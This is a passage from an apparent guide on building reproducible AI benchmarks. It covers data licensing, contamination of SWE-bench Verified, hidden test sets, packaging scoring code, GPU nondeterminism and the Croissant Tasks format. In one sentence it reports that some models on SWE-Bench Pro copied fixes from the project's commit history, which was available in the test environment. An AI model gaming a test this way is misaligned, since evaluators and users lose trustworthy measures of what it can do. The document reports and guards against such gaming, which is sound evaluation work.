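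Under a NoDerivatives clause, people may share the data but not altered versions of them. An organiser may choose it to prevent corrupted copies of a test from circulating. In machine learning, however, it is unclear what counts as an altered version. Researchers routinely crop and rotate images to enlarge a training set, and the clause may or may not cover the resulting images or a model trained on them. MLCommons had this problem when it published its own specification under such a licence to keep a single official text. It had to add a note assuring readers that they could adapt the document for internal use. An organiser who only wants to protect the official version can get most of the benefit from a version number, a DOI and a checksum.

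Requiring approval for access to openly licensed test data delays honest users without giving patients lasting protection. Under CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution, the first approved applicant may lawfully repost the data for everyone. If privacy requires restricted access, the organiser needs published approval criteria and an agreement that forbids redistribution. An institution should handle the requests, since Reinke and colleagues note that data can become unreachable when the researchers in charge leave.

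Naming a licence may not be enough either. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 1,015 Hugging Face datasets labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. These licences allow almost any reuse if the licence text and copyright notice are included. Only 3.5% of the datasets included the full licence text, and 2.3% included both the text and the notice. Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse without them may fall outside the licence and under ordinary copyright. Most of these were training datasets, and a missing file rarely means that the owner objects to reuse, but a cautious company may still decline the data. The three licences were written for software. A Creative Commons licence suits data better, and a link to it can replace the full text.

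Documentation was weaker still. Organisers adequately described how they had split the data in only 19% of tasks, and they fully documented the annotation protocol in 40%. They omitted the scanner or other acquisition device in 43% and the study population in 41%. They reported the patients' sex distribution in only 30%. Even with a perfect licence, someone needs all of this information to judge whether a model's score would carry over to another hospital.

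The study is limited to one field, in which privacy law makes sharing unusually hard, and it ends in 2023, before Croissant existed. Reviewers relied on public sources and sometimes on their own judgement, so an approval they recorded as missing may have been granted but not mentioned on a website. A legal expert reviewed the category descriptions, but nobody legally reviewed each case. "Potentially non-compliant" therefore describes what the organisers published and does not establish that they broke the law.

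### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Even a benchmark with none of the faults in that table can become useless because people can download it. Language models are trained on much of the public web, including published tests, and this contamination inflates their scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of 20 benchmarks, reports that some base models, before any fine-tuning, can reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for leaked items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

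New tests do not always reveal that a model was trained on test data. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a language model that its developers deliberately trained on benchmark test sets. Its scores also rose on several benchmarks outside that collection, by up to 17 points on CareQA, a test of healthcare knowledge. Outsiders who see only scores may have no way to tell such a model from one trained without test data.

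SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination can end a benchmark's usefulness. Each task in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, comes from a resolved problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and must write a fix that passes the project's tests, which it does not see. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers assigned to each, and in August 2024 released the 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became a standard part of announcements of new models.

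On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tasks and contamination, which made each other worse. In an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, 59.4% had serious defects, often tests that rejected correct solutions. In a task from Django, a web framework, the tests required a parameter named edit_only that the problem report did not ask for, so a programmer who had only the report would probably have failed. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that such a parameter had appeared around version 4.1.

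To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given each task's description, original fix and tests, and had up to 15 turns to draw out details from the other model. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed. For strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks.

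The published examples vary in strength. GPT-5.2 was told that a function should not query the database when the username is missing, and a good programmer could write the short fix from that hint alone. Gemini received only the task's identification number and returned the fix with its new validation pattern, and Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Guesswork cannot plausibly explain Gemini's and Claude's answers. OpenAI did not report what share of the 500 tasks each model had memorised, or how far scores would fall without them, so the audit shows that all three models were contaminated but does not measure the effect on the ranking.

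OpenAI advises benchmark authors to password-protect published test data and developers to respect canary strings. A canary string is a unique piece of text that authors insert into every benchmark file so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. *BetterBench*, a 2024 checklist for benchmark quality by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, also asks for a unique identifier in the test items, or for encryption. Unlike a DOI, which helps people find and reuse data, this identifier helps developers exclude it from training. It fails if a developer does not filter for it or if someone reposts the questions without it.

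Neither measure would have protected SWE-bench Verified from contamination, because the fixes are in the public source code of Django and the other projects, and model developers train on that code because it is useful. A benchmark built from public material is exposed before its release, so its creators can only test for contamination and report the results.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after an audit suggested that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, because some models had copied solutions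 from the project's history of changes, which was available in the test environment. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how its evaluators prevent this by deleting all project history after the original problem report and cutting off network access. Epoch AI still publishes scores on the benchmark, but labels it "Flawed".

### What to withhold, and what it costs

Organisers have four main ways to protect a test. Each limits what other people can reuse and what they can check.

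| Remedy | What others can reuse | What others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden labels: publish the questions, keep the answers | The questions, though only the organisers can score | Whether the questions are clear, but not whether the answers are right |
| Code brought to the data: participants submit models, organisers run them | A scoring service, for as long as it runs | The scoring code, if public |
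| Gated access: approved applicants receive the data | Everything, if approved | Everything, if approved |
| Refreshed items: new questions replace old ones | Old questions, once published | Old scores, once the questions are public |

Releasing test inputs while withholding their labels gives the least protection. The median test set in the biomedical study held 102 cases, and a specialist could easily label that many images. Withholding labels works better when people can't work them out from the inputs, as in the HDR butterfly task, where the labels came from DNA. For language models, the released questions may also enter training data, and answers written by other people may follow.

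Running participants' code where the data are held protects both the questions and the answers, and it has become the norm in biomedical imaging. Until 2021, organisers asked for predictions in more than 70% of tasks each year. By 2023, 75% of tasks required participants to submit an algorithm or code. However, only 31% of the challenges still accepted entries after they had officially ended. Once the service closes, later researchers cannot use the hidden test, however good its metadata are. Many commercial language models also run only on their developers' servers, so organisers have to send the questions out and trust the company not to keep them.

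Errors in test data are also harder to find when the data is secret. OpenAI could find the defective tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it had all the tasks, tests and original fixes. If the organisers had kept these on their own servers, participants could not have told whether they failed a task because it was hard or because it was broken. Hidden tests therefore need outside reviewers who can inspect the items in confidence.

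Gated access allows this kind of inspection, but every approved copy is another possible leak, and someone has to answer the requests. Reinke and colleagues cite a study of published papers in which authors who offered data "upon request" shared them about as rarely as authors who offered nothing. Croissant 1.1 can express some of the conditions, such as "non-commercial use", in machine-readable codes. These codes help a researcher's software reject unsuitable data, but they will not stop a crawler that ignores them.

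Regularly replacing the test questions keeps them newer than the models' training data, but the organisers have to write new ones indefinitely. Replacing questions also makes scores harder to compare. For example, a model that scores 70% on the March questions is better than one that scores 74% on the June questions if the June set is 6 points easier. To tell which model is better, the organisers have to run both on the same questions, so they need to keep access to older models or reuse some questions in every round.

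Most organisers combine these methods. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common arrangement of a public set for development, a private set for the official score, and regular updates. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, withholds only the live items with their reference meanings and scoring notes, and publishes the method, the results and some examples. An outside team could then write its own items and test the same claims. *M-GATE* also argues that readers can trust the scores without seeing the items, because the judge models were validated against professional annotators. That validation supports the judges' marks but does not show that the hidden sentences are clear, varied or correct.

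*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that keeping tests private makes them less useful. It proposes publishing them in a form that people can use to evaluate models but that models cannot learn from. This would remove most of the conflict between openness and validity, but the paper only calls for research on such a form, so organisers cannot yet rely on it.

A simpler step, available now, is for the organisers to compute the checksum of the hidden file and publish it with the public metadata before the first submission. If the answers are short, such as a hundred yes-or-no labels, they should first add a line of random characters to the file so that nobody can find the answers by trying combinations. When the organisers retire the benchmark, they release the file, and anyone can confirm that it matches the checksum, rescore the old submissions and look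 for errors in the answers. Until then, outsiders have to take the scores on trust, but they know the organisers cannot change the test unnoticed.

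## Packaging scoring code that runs on someone else's machine

Rescoring old submissions after a hidden test set is released requires scoring code that still runs. Much published benchmark code does not run as supplied, and each user then repairs it privately. A benchmark's authors can prevent most of these failures by adding a few files to the repository. Challenge organisers must also decide whether participants submit predictions or the program that produces them. Even well-packaged code can give different scores on different computers, so authors need to state how large a difference is acceptable.

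### How often benchmark code runs

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the code of 31 benchmarks that test the safety of large language models. They looked for every such benchmark on three topics (prompt injection, jailbreaks and hallucination) published between the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and 1 November 2024. Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, independently followed each repository's instructions on a server with four Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs). They gave up on a repository if it still failed after four hours of setup and debugging. When their results differed, the better one counted. The manual work took more than 220 person-hours.

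The example scripts of 12 benchmarks (39%) ran without modification. Nine more ran after repairs, three never ran, and seven benchmarks had no public code. Only five (16%) had an installation guide that worked and listed every necessary version. Another 13% had guides that worked but left out versions, and about 45% had guides with faults. The most common problems were mismatched library versions and scripts that pointed to folders missing from the tester's computer. The repositories that ran took about two hours on average to debug and execute.

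Chu and colleagues describe the 39% as a share of repositories, but it is a share of all 31 papers. Half of the 24 benchmarks that had code ran unmodified. That is a better measure of packaging, and it is still low given that the testers were experienced and the scoring rule was lenient.

Chu and colleagues used citations per day as a stand-in for adoption. They found no significant correlation between adoption and scores from Pylint, a program that checks code for errors and poor style. Benchmarks with runnable code had significantly more citations per day than those without accessible code, but benchmarks whose code needed repairs did not. Adoption also rose with the prominence of the best-known author (a correlation of 0.71 with that author's h-index, a citation-based measure of standing). Chu and colleagues blame academic incentives, since reviewers do not assess a repository's code and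 citation counts do not measure its quality. These are correlations, and prominent authors may also design better benchmarks.

The study found no significant improvement in code quality or runnability over the two years. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because the four half-year groups contained only 2, 9, 16 and 3 benchmarks. The only significant improvement was in the availability of installation guides, and it depends on a single early benchmark that lacked a guide. The study covered nearly all the benchmarks on three topics, so it does show that faulty packaging was common among safety benchmarks up to November 2024. It doesn't show how later benchmarks or those in other fields compare, or whether the faulty code was broken at release or broke later.

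Newer measurements cover other kinds of research code. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) tested 100 code packages from ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. Forty ran, though 15 of those required major changes. Another 24 ran partly and 36 did not run. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) used an automated search to examine 6,098 GitHub repositories from papers published between 2023 and 2025 that ran language models locally. Only 63% contained a file specifying the software environment.

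The most recent figures come from *ReproBridge*, in which Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had five people, helped by coding agents, try to reproduce 1,463 results from 36 papers at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Missing files, dependencies or bugs blocked 12.7% of the results, and another 12.5% ran but gave incompatible numbers. These figures are better than those from the safety-benchmark study, but they do not show that packaging has improved, because Wang and colleagues had excluded papers without usable code and their testers were free to make repairs.

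### One missing version number

A benchmark can break if its list of dependencies omits version numbers. For example, programs use the OpenAI Python library to send prompts to OpenAI's models. Version 1.0.0 of the library replaced the command for requesting an answer, `openai.ChatCompletion.create`, with `client.chat.completions.create`. If a benchmark uses the old command and lists the library only as "openai", a new user's computer installs the latest version and the program fails at its first request.

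Chu and colleagues found the OpenAI library in 21 of the 27 public repositories. Four of these used the old command without specifying a version. Two others mixed old and new commands, so no single version could run all their code.

To repair these failures, one tester rewrote the commands according to OpenAI's migration guide, while the other wrote code that translated between the old and new forms or altered the library itself. Both repairs worked, but neither was part of the published benchmark, so two papers could report scores on the same benchmark after running different code. Chu and colleagues do not report scores for the two repaired versions, so the effect on results is unknown. They cite a user's report that different versions of the library gave very different responses to the same prompt with the same random seed.

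Pinning `openai==0.28` in the dependency file would have prevented the crash in the first four repositories. The other two needed a full run of the benchmark in a fresh environment before release.

### What to put in the package

Packaging starts with a public repository containing the code that produced the published scores. Pape and colleagues found that 460 of the repositories they examined had been deleted, were empty or contained only documentation. An archived copy with a DOI protects against deletion. Duarte and colleagues offer a free project template that asks for a licence and the DOIs of the data and code, and asks whether to include a container recipe. Zenodo's GitHub integration can then create a new archive entry for each release.

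The repository needs a dependency file that gives an exact version for every package, including packages that other packages require. The file also has to be where users expect it, in a format their tools can read. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examined code from 18 papers on finding software vulnerabilities with language models. Five of these code releases had no dependency file in their main folder, and two had one that pip, Python's standard installer, could not use. Installing the missing dependencies took a median of 42 seconds, so fixing these faults before release would have taken little effort. In four cases, installing them wasn't enough because the code also relied on outside services or datasets.

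A container includes the parts of the environment that a list of Python packages leaves out, such as system libraries. Without one, a user may be unable to install libraries that work together. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an AI agent could not install compatible image-processing libraries for a newer GPU. Another agent, given the versions and build steps that had worked, completed all six measurements without changing the code. Only one of the safety benchmarks came with a container.

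Containers still depend on the type of processor. The organisers of *The CausalBench challenge* (2023), a competition on inferring gene networks, knew that people had previously submitted containers built for ARM processors instead of the more usual x86, so they extracted each entrant's code and installed it in a fresh environment on their own machines. The HDR organisers avoided the problem by supplying a shared container. Authors should state the processor type and identify the container by its checksum, since a label such as "latest" may later point to a different container.

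The package also needs an example script that scores a small sample within minutes. Without it, a user may wait hours to learn that a file is missing, or may blame a new model for a fault in the installation.

The example is much more useful if its expected output is published, because some errors produce no warning. The code for a paper on shrinking neural networks ran normally but assigned all 10,000 validation images to a single class. Its error measure was 8.898, against 2.303 in the paper. After a repair, an AI agent obtained 2.288. Without the published figure, a user might have concluded that the model was poor. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of AI coding agents, shows a good way to publish expected output. Its repository has a file that lists the command for reproducing each main claim, and it stores the printed output of every analysis quoted in the paper.

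An installation guide should give the Python version, the commands in order and the location for the data, and it should avoid paths that exist only on the author's computer. It should also explain how to turn the program's output into the published score. In another case from Wang and colleagues, the code calculated four distances, but nothing specified how to combine them. An AI agent added them and reported 60, but the published value, 15, was their average.

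Benchmark developers should also record the model and number of GPUs, the numerical precision, the batch size and the random seeds. A seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, and reusing it repeats those choices. Without this record, a user whose score is a point lower than the published one cannot tell whether the cause is an installation error or ordinary variation.

Wang and colleagues tested how much several of these parts help. An AI model, Opus 5, prepared packages containing repaired code, an environment setup, launch scripts and a written guide. Another model, Sonnet 5, then tried to reproduce 287 results from 12 papers, using either the full package or a version with one part removed.

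| What Sonnet 5 received | Results reproduced |
|---|---|
| Full package | 93.0% |
| Full package without launch scripts | 89.9% |
| Full package without the guide | 89.2% |
| Full package without the environment setup | 88.5% |
| Full package with the original, unrepaired code | 87.8% |
| The paper's original code only | 73.9% |

Removing any one part did less damage than withholding the whole package, probably because the agent could reconstruct some of the missing information from the rest. The ranking of the four parts is uncertain, since Wang and colleagues ran this test once and neighbouring rows differ by only two or three results. Preparing a package cost about $140 in model fees per paper, though authors who write these files while developing a benchmark should need less work.

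### Submitting predictions or submitting code

Code submission keeps the test set hidden and lets organisers rerun every entry on new data, but they have to supply computers and get participants' programs to run. If participants submit predictions instead, organisers need only a scoring script, and participants can use any hardware or programming language, or a commercial model that they could not hand over.

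The 2024 HiggsML Uncertainty Challenge was a large test of code submission. FAIR Universe, a project involving Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and several universities, ran it to improve measurements of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. Participants estimated the number of Higgs events in a set of simulated particle collisions, relative to the number that theory predicts. They gave each estimate as an interval that should contain the true value 68.27% of the time. The organisers distorted the test data to imitate errors such as a badly calibrated detector.

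According to *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024), the organisers released 280 million simulated collisions on Zenodo with a Croissant file and kept another 120 million private. A GitHub repository holds the scoring code, a small data sample, simple baseline models and a notebook that installs the packages and trains a first model. Entries took much the same form as in the HDR challenge, and participants could again test the format with a dummy entry, according to FAIR Universe's *Codabench Tutorial*.

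*HiggsML Uncertainty Challenge* (Bhimji, Calafiura and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers connected Codabench to Perlmutter, a supercomputer with more than 7,000 GPUs. A small program checked Codabench for new entries and requested computing jobs on Perlmutter. Workers there ran the entries in containers on many test sets in parallel, and the results went back to the leaderboard. The presentation warns participants that results on the platform could differ from those of their own tests.

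Because the organisers had the code, they could repeat the evaluation on a much larger scale. During the competition, they scored each entry on a different set of 1,000 simulated experiments. For the final ranking, they ran the entries on the same 100,000 new experiments.

| Team | Public leaderboard | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| HEPHY | 0.878 | −0.582 |
| Ibrahime | 0.823 | −0.576 |
| Hzume | 0.179 | −2.16 |

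HEPHY led the leaderboard but fell very slightly behind on the new data, and a statistical check showed that the organisers could not reliably rank the top two teams. They declared a tie and gave each of the two $2,000. If teams had submitted only prediction files, the organisers would have had to send out the new data and ask every team for new predictions.

The general fall in scores probably comes from the scoring formula, which rewards narrow intervals and penalises those that contain the true value too often or too rarely. The formula allows the share of intervals containing the true value to differ from 68.27% by up to two standard errors. The standard error shrinks as the number of experiments grows, so this tolerance falls from 2.9 percentage points with 1,000 experiments to 0.3 with 100,000. An entry whose intervals contained the true value 67% of the time would avoid the penalty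 on the leaderboard but lose more than seven points in the final, if the formula treats all the experiments as one set.

Benato and colleagues give a limit of 20 seconds per experiment, at which a single final evaluation could take 23 days on one processor. *FAIR Universe 2024* (Bhimji, Calafiura and colleagues, 2025) gives the limit as 10 seconds. Participants need one correct figure to decide how large a model to build. It should preferably be in the starting kit, where the code can enforce it.

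Organisers without a supercomputer can combine the two methods. In *Weak Lensing Uncertainty Challenge* (2025), FAIR Universe's competition on measuring the universe from distorted images of galaxies, participants submitted predictions in the first phase. Candidates for prizes then had to send a short report and code that the organisers could review, within five days of the phase ending. With this approach, organisers don't have to run every entry, but they learn only at the end if code is unusable.

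### Why identical code can give different numbers

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a total. In the 16-bit format that many language models use, the available numbers just above 2,048 are two apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which the computer rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 does the same. Adding the two 1s first gives a total of 2,050. GPUs divide long sums among thousands of small processors, and the grouping depends on the hardware and the software that controls it.

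*EigenAI* (2026), a proposal for repeatable computation, explains that GPU generations also differ in rounding and in how they combine a multiplication and an addition into a single step. Even on one GPU, the batch size, or number of prompts processed together, can change the order of operations, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026).

These differences are tiny, but a language model can magnify them. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and if two candidates are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one it picks, which changes the text that every later token depends on. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the variation in accuracy when models ran on two or four GPUs. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation reached 8.39 percentage points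 for one model. On a set of 500 problems, it never exceeded 1.60 points.

The choice of inference engine, the program that runs a trained model, can matter even more. Pape and colleagues ran five models on six engines with the same model weights, container, GPU and prompts, and had each model always choose the most likely token. One model scored 78.47% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the reference engine but 61.87% with Ollama. Much of this gap came from hidden settings. Ollama added an extra token to the start of the prompt and penalised repeated words, and correcting the penalty alone raised the model's score by 11.67 points. Smaller differences remained after corrections, and Pape and colleagues found no numerical cause that consistently raised or lowered scores. The engine and its settings therefore belong in the package alongside the GPU model.

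Some differences that appear to come from hardware have other causes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared three types of GPU running identical software. When the runs extended over two calendar days, the share of prompts with different outputs differed by up to 37.60 percentage points, in cases that would otherwise have shown no difference. Some models' prompt templates insert the current date, which would have this effect, so a benchmark should fix the date in its prompts.

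Given these differences, benchmark authors have to choose a tolerance for reproduced scores. In Wang and colleagues' method, five people reproduce a result on separate servers, and a new result counts as compatible if it lies within about three standard deviations of the average of their scores, or within 1% of that average if that range is wider. If the five scores average 70% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the accepted range is about 68.8% to 71.2%.

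The five runs should cover different machines and, where users may choose, different engines. In Pape and colleagues' experiment, the reference engine and Ollama each gave the same GSM8K score for all 12 random seeds, but their scores were more than 16 points apart. Repeating the test on only one engine would have made the score look perfectly stable.

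## Describing the evaluation so that a machine can read it

An evaluation's working code contains every choice its authors made, but a reader has to study the code to find them. Most people rely on the paper or the README instead, and these often leave out prompts, data splits or details of the metric. Several groups now record such details in structured files that a program can check. Benjelloun and colleagues designed one of these formats, Croissant Tasks, so that an AI agent could rebuild an evaluation without the original code.

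### What papers and README files leave out

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) starts from two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's repository, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which score to cite. The two teams had used different scaffolds, the programs that let a model run commands and edit files. The official scaffold had also changed while keeping the same name, so its exact version was hard to recover.

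They then scored 12 well-known benchmark papers and their repositories on five fields: the benchmark's identity, the harness, the inference settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. Each field earned 0, 0.5 or 1. The eight benchmarks for AI agents averaged 0.38, and four older tests, including MMLU, averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers identified its container by checksum, and only two of the 12 papers fully disclosed their inference settings. The original SWE-bench paper, for example, reports greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely token) but gives neither the evaluation date nor the engine that ran the open model.

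One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and some rules were strict. The SWE-bench paper, for example, received zero for its harness although it tested models without an agent scaffold. The average excluded fields that did not apply, which may have favoured the older tests. The ranking of individual papers is therefore less reliable than the general finding that important details are missing.

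Larger samples show the same pattern. In *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, a 2026 review of current practice, 75.17% of papers described their prompts at least in part, and about three in ten gave no configuration settings. Of the 50,461 reported results examined in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), 96.5% lacked at least one item from a minimal set needed for reproduction.

Data splits cause similar problems. *A comprehensive and trustworthy benchmark of AI methods for change detection* cites an earlier investigation of WHU-CD, a dataset of aerial images. It found that a popular random split inflated scores because roughly 85% of the test patches were also in the training set. If a paper names only the dataset, readers cannot tell whether its authors used that split or the official one.

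Some details are public but hard to find. CoRe, a test of reasoning about program code, gives its temperature, output limit and number of retries within four sentences on page 30 of a 55-page paper. The paper on SAGE-Eval, which tests whether models apply safety facts to new situations, says that a language model judges the answers, but the judge's full prompt is only in the code repository. Authors can easily overlook such gaps because their own program already contains the missing values.

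Checklists and model cards prompt authors to report more, but people fill them in with ordinary prose. Benjelloun and colleagues point out that the results tables in these documents have no link to the code or data behind them, so a program cannot check the results against either.

### How Croissant Tasks describes an evaluation

Croissant Tasks, published in May 2026, extends the Croissant dataset format to the evaluation as a whole. Its files use JSON-LD, a text format that gives each item an identifier to which other files can link. Six properties describe a task:

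| Property | What it holds | In MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| `input` | Data that the task uses | The questions, and worked examples for the prompt |
| `output` | Data that the task produces | One letter per question |
| `implementation` | The model, system or code that does the task | A language model |
| `execution` | The computing environment and settings | Temperature, library versions |
| `evaluation` | Metrics and their values | Accuracy |
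| `subTask` | Smaller tasks within the task | Groups of subjects, such as the humanities |

One file can describe a single finished run. For a benchmark or challenge, the organiser publishes one problem file, and each participant adds a short solution file that links to it. In the problem file, a property holds either an actual value or a placeholder, called a "Spec" in the vocabulary, for something that the solution must supply. A placeholder can also state requirements, such as the form of an answer.

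Organisers choose which parts of an evaluation to fix and which to leave open. A model benchmark fixes the questions and leaves the model open. A test of computing speed can fix the model, its input and its output, and leave the hardware open. A coding competition fixes the data, and participants supply the program.

### A record for MMLU, step by step

An organiser describing MMLU would start with the input, a link to the questions on Hugging Face. The output is a placeholder for a single text field, which must contain one letter from A to D. The organiser adds a second placeholder for the model and a third for accuracy. Finally, the organiser adds a subtask for each group of subjects. The humanities subtask has two inputs, its questions and the worked examples. It links to the identifiers of the existing output and evaluation requirements, so the organiser writes them only once.

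Without the technical prefixes and punctuation, the problem file amounts to this:

```
PROBLEM: mmlu
  input            link to the MMLU questions
  output           OPEN: one text field, a letter from A to D
  implementation   OPEN: any model
  evaluation       OPEN: accuracy
  subTask          humanities
    input          humanities questions; worked examples
    output         same as above
    evaluation     same as above
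```

A participant then replaces each open item with something concrete. The settings in this example are invented:

```
SOLUTION: mmlu-small-model
  isBasedOn        mmlu
  implementation   small GPT model, through OpenAI's API
  execution        temperature 0; five worked examples
  output           link to the model's answers
  evaluation       accuracy = 25.9
  subTask          humanities, with its own answers and accuracy
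```

Benjelloun and colleagues supply a validator, a program that checks each file against a set of rules. For example, if a participant copies the problem file and fills in the model and the score but forgets to replace the output placeholder with a link to the answers, the validator rejects the file because a solution must not contain placeholders. Without this rule, the participant could publish a score that nobody could recompute from the answers. The validator also rejects a solution that does not link to a problem, one that has no model or code, and a result that has a metric but no number.

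The rules that Benjelloun and colleagues list check the structure of each file but do not compare the solution's contents with the problem's requirements. A solution that reports an F1 score would pass even if the problem asks for accuracy. So would a solution whose answer file contains "The answer is B" instead of "B", because the validator does not open the answer file. Another program could check both, because the problem file contains the expected metric and the permitted letters.

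Three kinds of detail are harder to express. The first is the definition of the metric. The format has no fixed list of metrics, and its guidance is to copy the paper's wording and keep detailed scoring rules in separate documentation. A file that gives the metric as "accuracy" does not specify whether to average over questions or over subjects. In the earlier two-subject example, that choice made the difference between 54% and 70%. The HDR challenge's "false positive rate" would be just as easy to misread in this format.

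The vocabulary also has no property for prompts, so an author has to put the prompt in the input data, list it among the settings or leave it in the linked code. A solution can list settings such as temperature, but the vocabulary defines no way for the problem file to require every participant to use a particular value.

Tests can fill part of the gap. A problem file can link to tests that a participant's program must pass, along with the command that runs them. For MMLU, an organiser could supply sample answers in two subjects and require the program to return an accuracy of 54%. A program that averaged the two subjects' accuracies would fail.

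### Two experiments on five papers

Benjelloun and colleagues tested the format on five benchmark papers that NeurIPS had accepted as oral or spotlight presentations in 2025. In the first experiment, an AI agent read each paper and wrote the task files, and human experts compared them with the paper. In the second, a coding agent wrote the evaluation from scratch, using either the task file or the paper's PDF. The team monitored the agent's web access to keep it from fetching the original code. The agent received at most three guiding prompts from humans, and experts judged how many metrics it had implemented correctly.

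| Benchmark | What it tests | Fields extracted from the paper | Metrics correct, from task file | Metrics correct, from PDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbsenceBench | Noticing what is missing from a text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CoRe | Reasoning about program code | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| MedSG-Bench | Locating regions in series of medical images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NOVA | Finding and diagnosing rare anomalies in brain scans | 100% | 85.7% | 50% |
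| SAGE-Eval | Applying safety facts to new situations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 97.4% | 97.1% | 90% |

The whole shortfall in extraction comes from three of CoRe's settings that the agent missed on its first attempt. It found all three in a later run on the same paper, so the format could hold them but the extraction was inconsistent. The 97.4% measures how well the agent copied what the papers contained. If a paper is incomplete, the file will be too, even with perfect extraction. SAGE-Eval scored 100% although its paper lacks the full judge prompt. According to an appendix, MedSG-Bench has 23 of 24 categories of field, and its paper never gives the settings in the missing category.

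The whole difference in the second experiment comes from NOVA, where the agent implemented 12 of 14 metrics correctly from the task file and 7 of 14 from the PDF. On the other four benchmarks it reached 100% from both sources. The five-metric difference on NOVA is a gap of 35.7 points, or 7.1 points when averaged over the five benchmarks. The count of 12 is doubtful, because the appendix names three metrics that the agent got wrong with the task file. That would leave 11 correct, or 78.6%, and lower the task-file average to 95.7%.

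Human guidance may explain part of the remaining difference between the two runs. In the task-file run, one prompt explained exactly how to compute Top-1 and Top-5 accuracy, which measure whether the right diagnosis is the model's first suggestion or among its first five. These are two of the metrics the agent got wrong when it worked from the PDF, because it compared diagnoses using Gemini instead of GPT-4o, which the paper specifies. Benjelloun and colleagues do not say what guidance the agent received in the PDF run.

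The task files did have one clear advantage. When given full PDFs, the agent sometimes stopped early and left out metrics, apparently because the documents overloaded it. This did not happen with the shorter task files. With both formats, the agent sometimes replaced a complicated metric with a simpler one.

Because of cost, the team tried only one baseline per paper (in four model sizes for MedSG-Bench) and ran only part of CoRe and MedSG-Bench. They describe the experiments as a feasibility test, and five prominent papers cannot show how the format would perform on ordinary ones.

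### Can a specification replace the code?

Benjelloun and colleagues conclude that the task files alone are sufficient for automated reproduction. That conclusion depends on counting correctly implemented metrics. The scores from the rebuilt evaluations are less reassuring. This table gives, for each benchmark, the score on which the two routes differed most:

| Benchmark and score | Published | From task file | From PDF |
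|---|---|---|---|
| AbsenceBench, F1 on GitHub changes | 40.00 | 23.36 | 44.65 |
| CoRe, F1 | 92.49 | 94.58 | 80.20 |
| MedSG-Bench, overlap with the correct region (largest model) | 26.45 | 14.39 | 28.08 |
| NOVA, precision in locating anomalies (mAP@30) | 20.16 | 6.07 | 35.86 |
| SAGE-Eval, safety score | 30.77 | 34.62 | 32.69 |

The AbsenceBench result shows what can go wrong when a file lacks the prompt. In this part of the benchmark, the model has to find lines removed from a record of code changes. The paper's prompt directs the model to the changed lines. The agent that had only the task file wrote a more general prompt, and the model then listed an average of 26 lines per example, compared with 13 under the paper's prompt and fewer than 4 in the correct answer. Both versions counted as 100% correct because the metric was right.

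For CoRe, the extraction missed the paper's limit of 2,048 output tokens, and this omission helped. The agent working from the PDF applied the limit, and 15 of its 489 responses were invalid, probably because the model's hidden reasoning counts towards the limit. The other agent did not have the limit and produced no invalid responses. CoRe also avoided AbsenceBench's problem by storing the complete prompt, with instructions and worked examples, beside every question in the dataset. Other benchmark authors can do the same, so that a new implementation at least gives the model the same prompt.

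Changes in the models complicate the comparison. The AbsenceBench team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since discontinued, so Benjelloun and colleagues ran Claude 4 Sonnet. For NOVA they replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experts judged the metric behind the NOVA score of 6.07 correct, so the difference from 20.16 could come from the model, the prompt or another detail. The PDF route's score of 35.86 came from a wrong formula.

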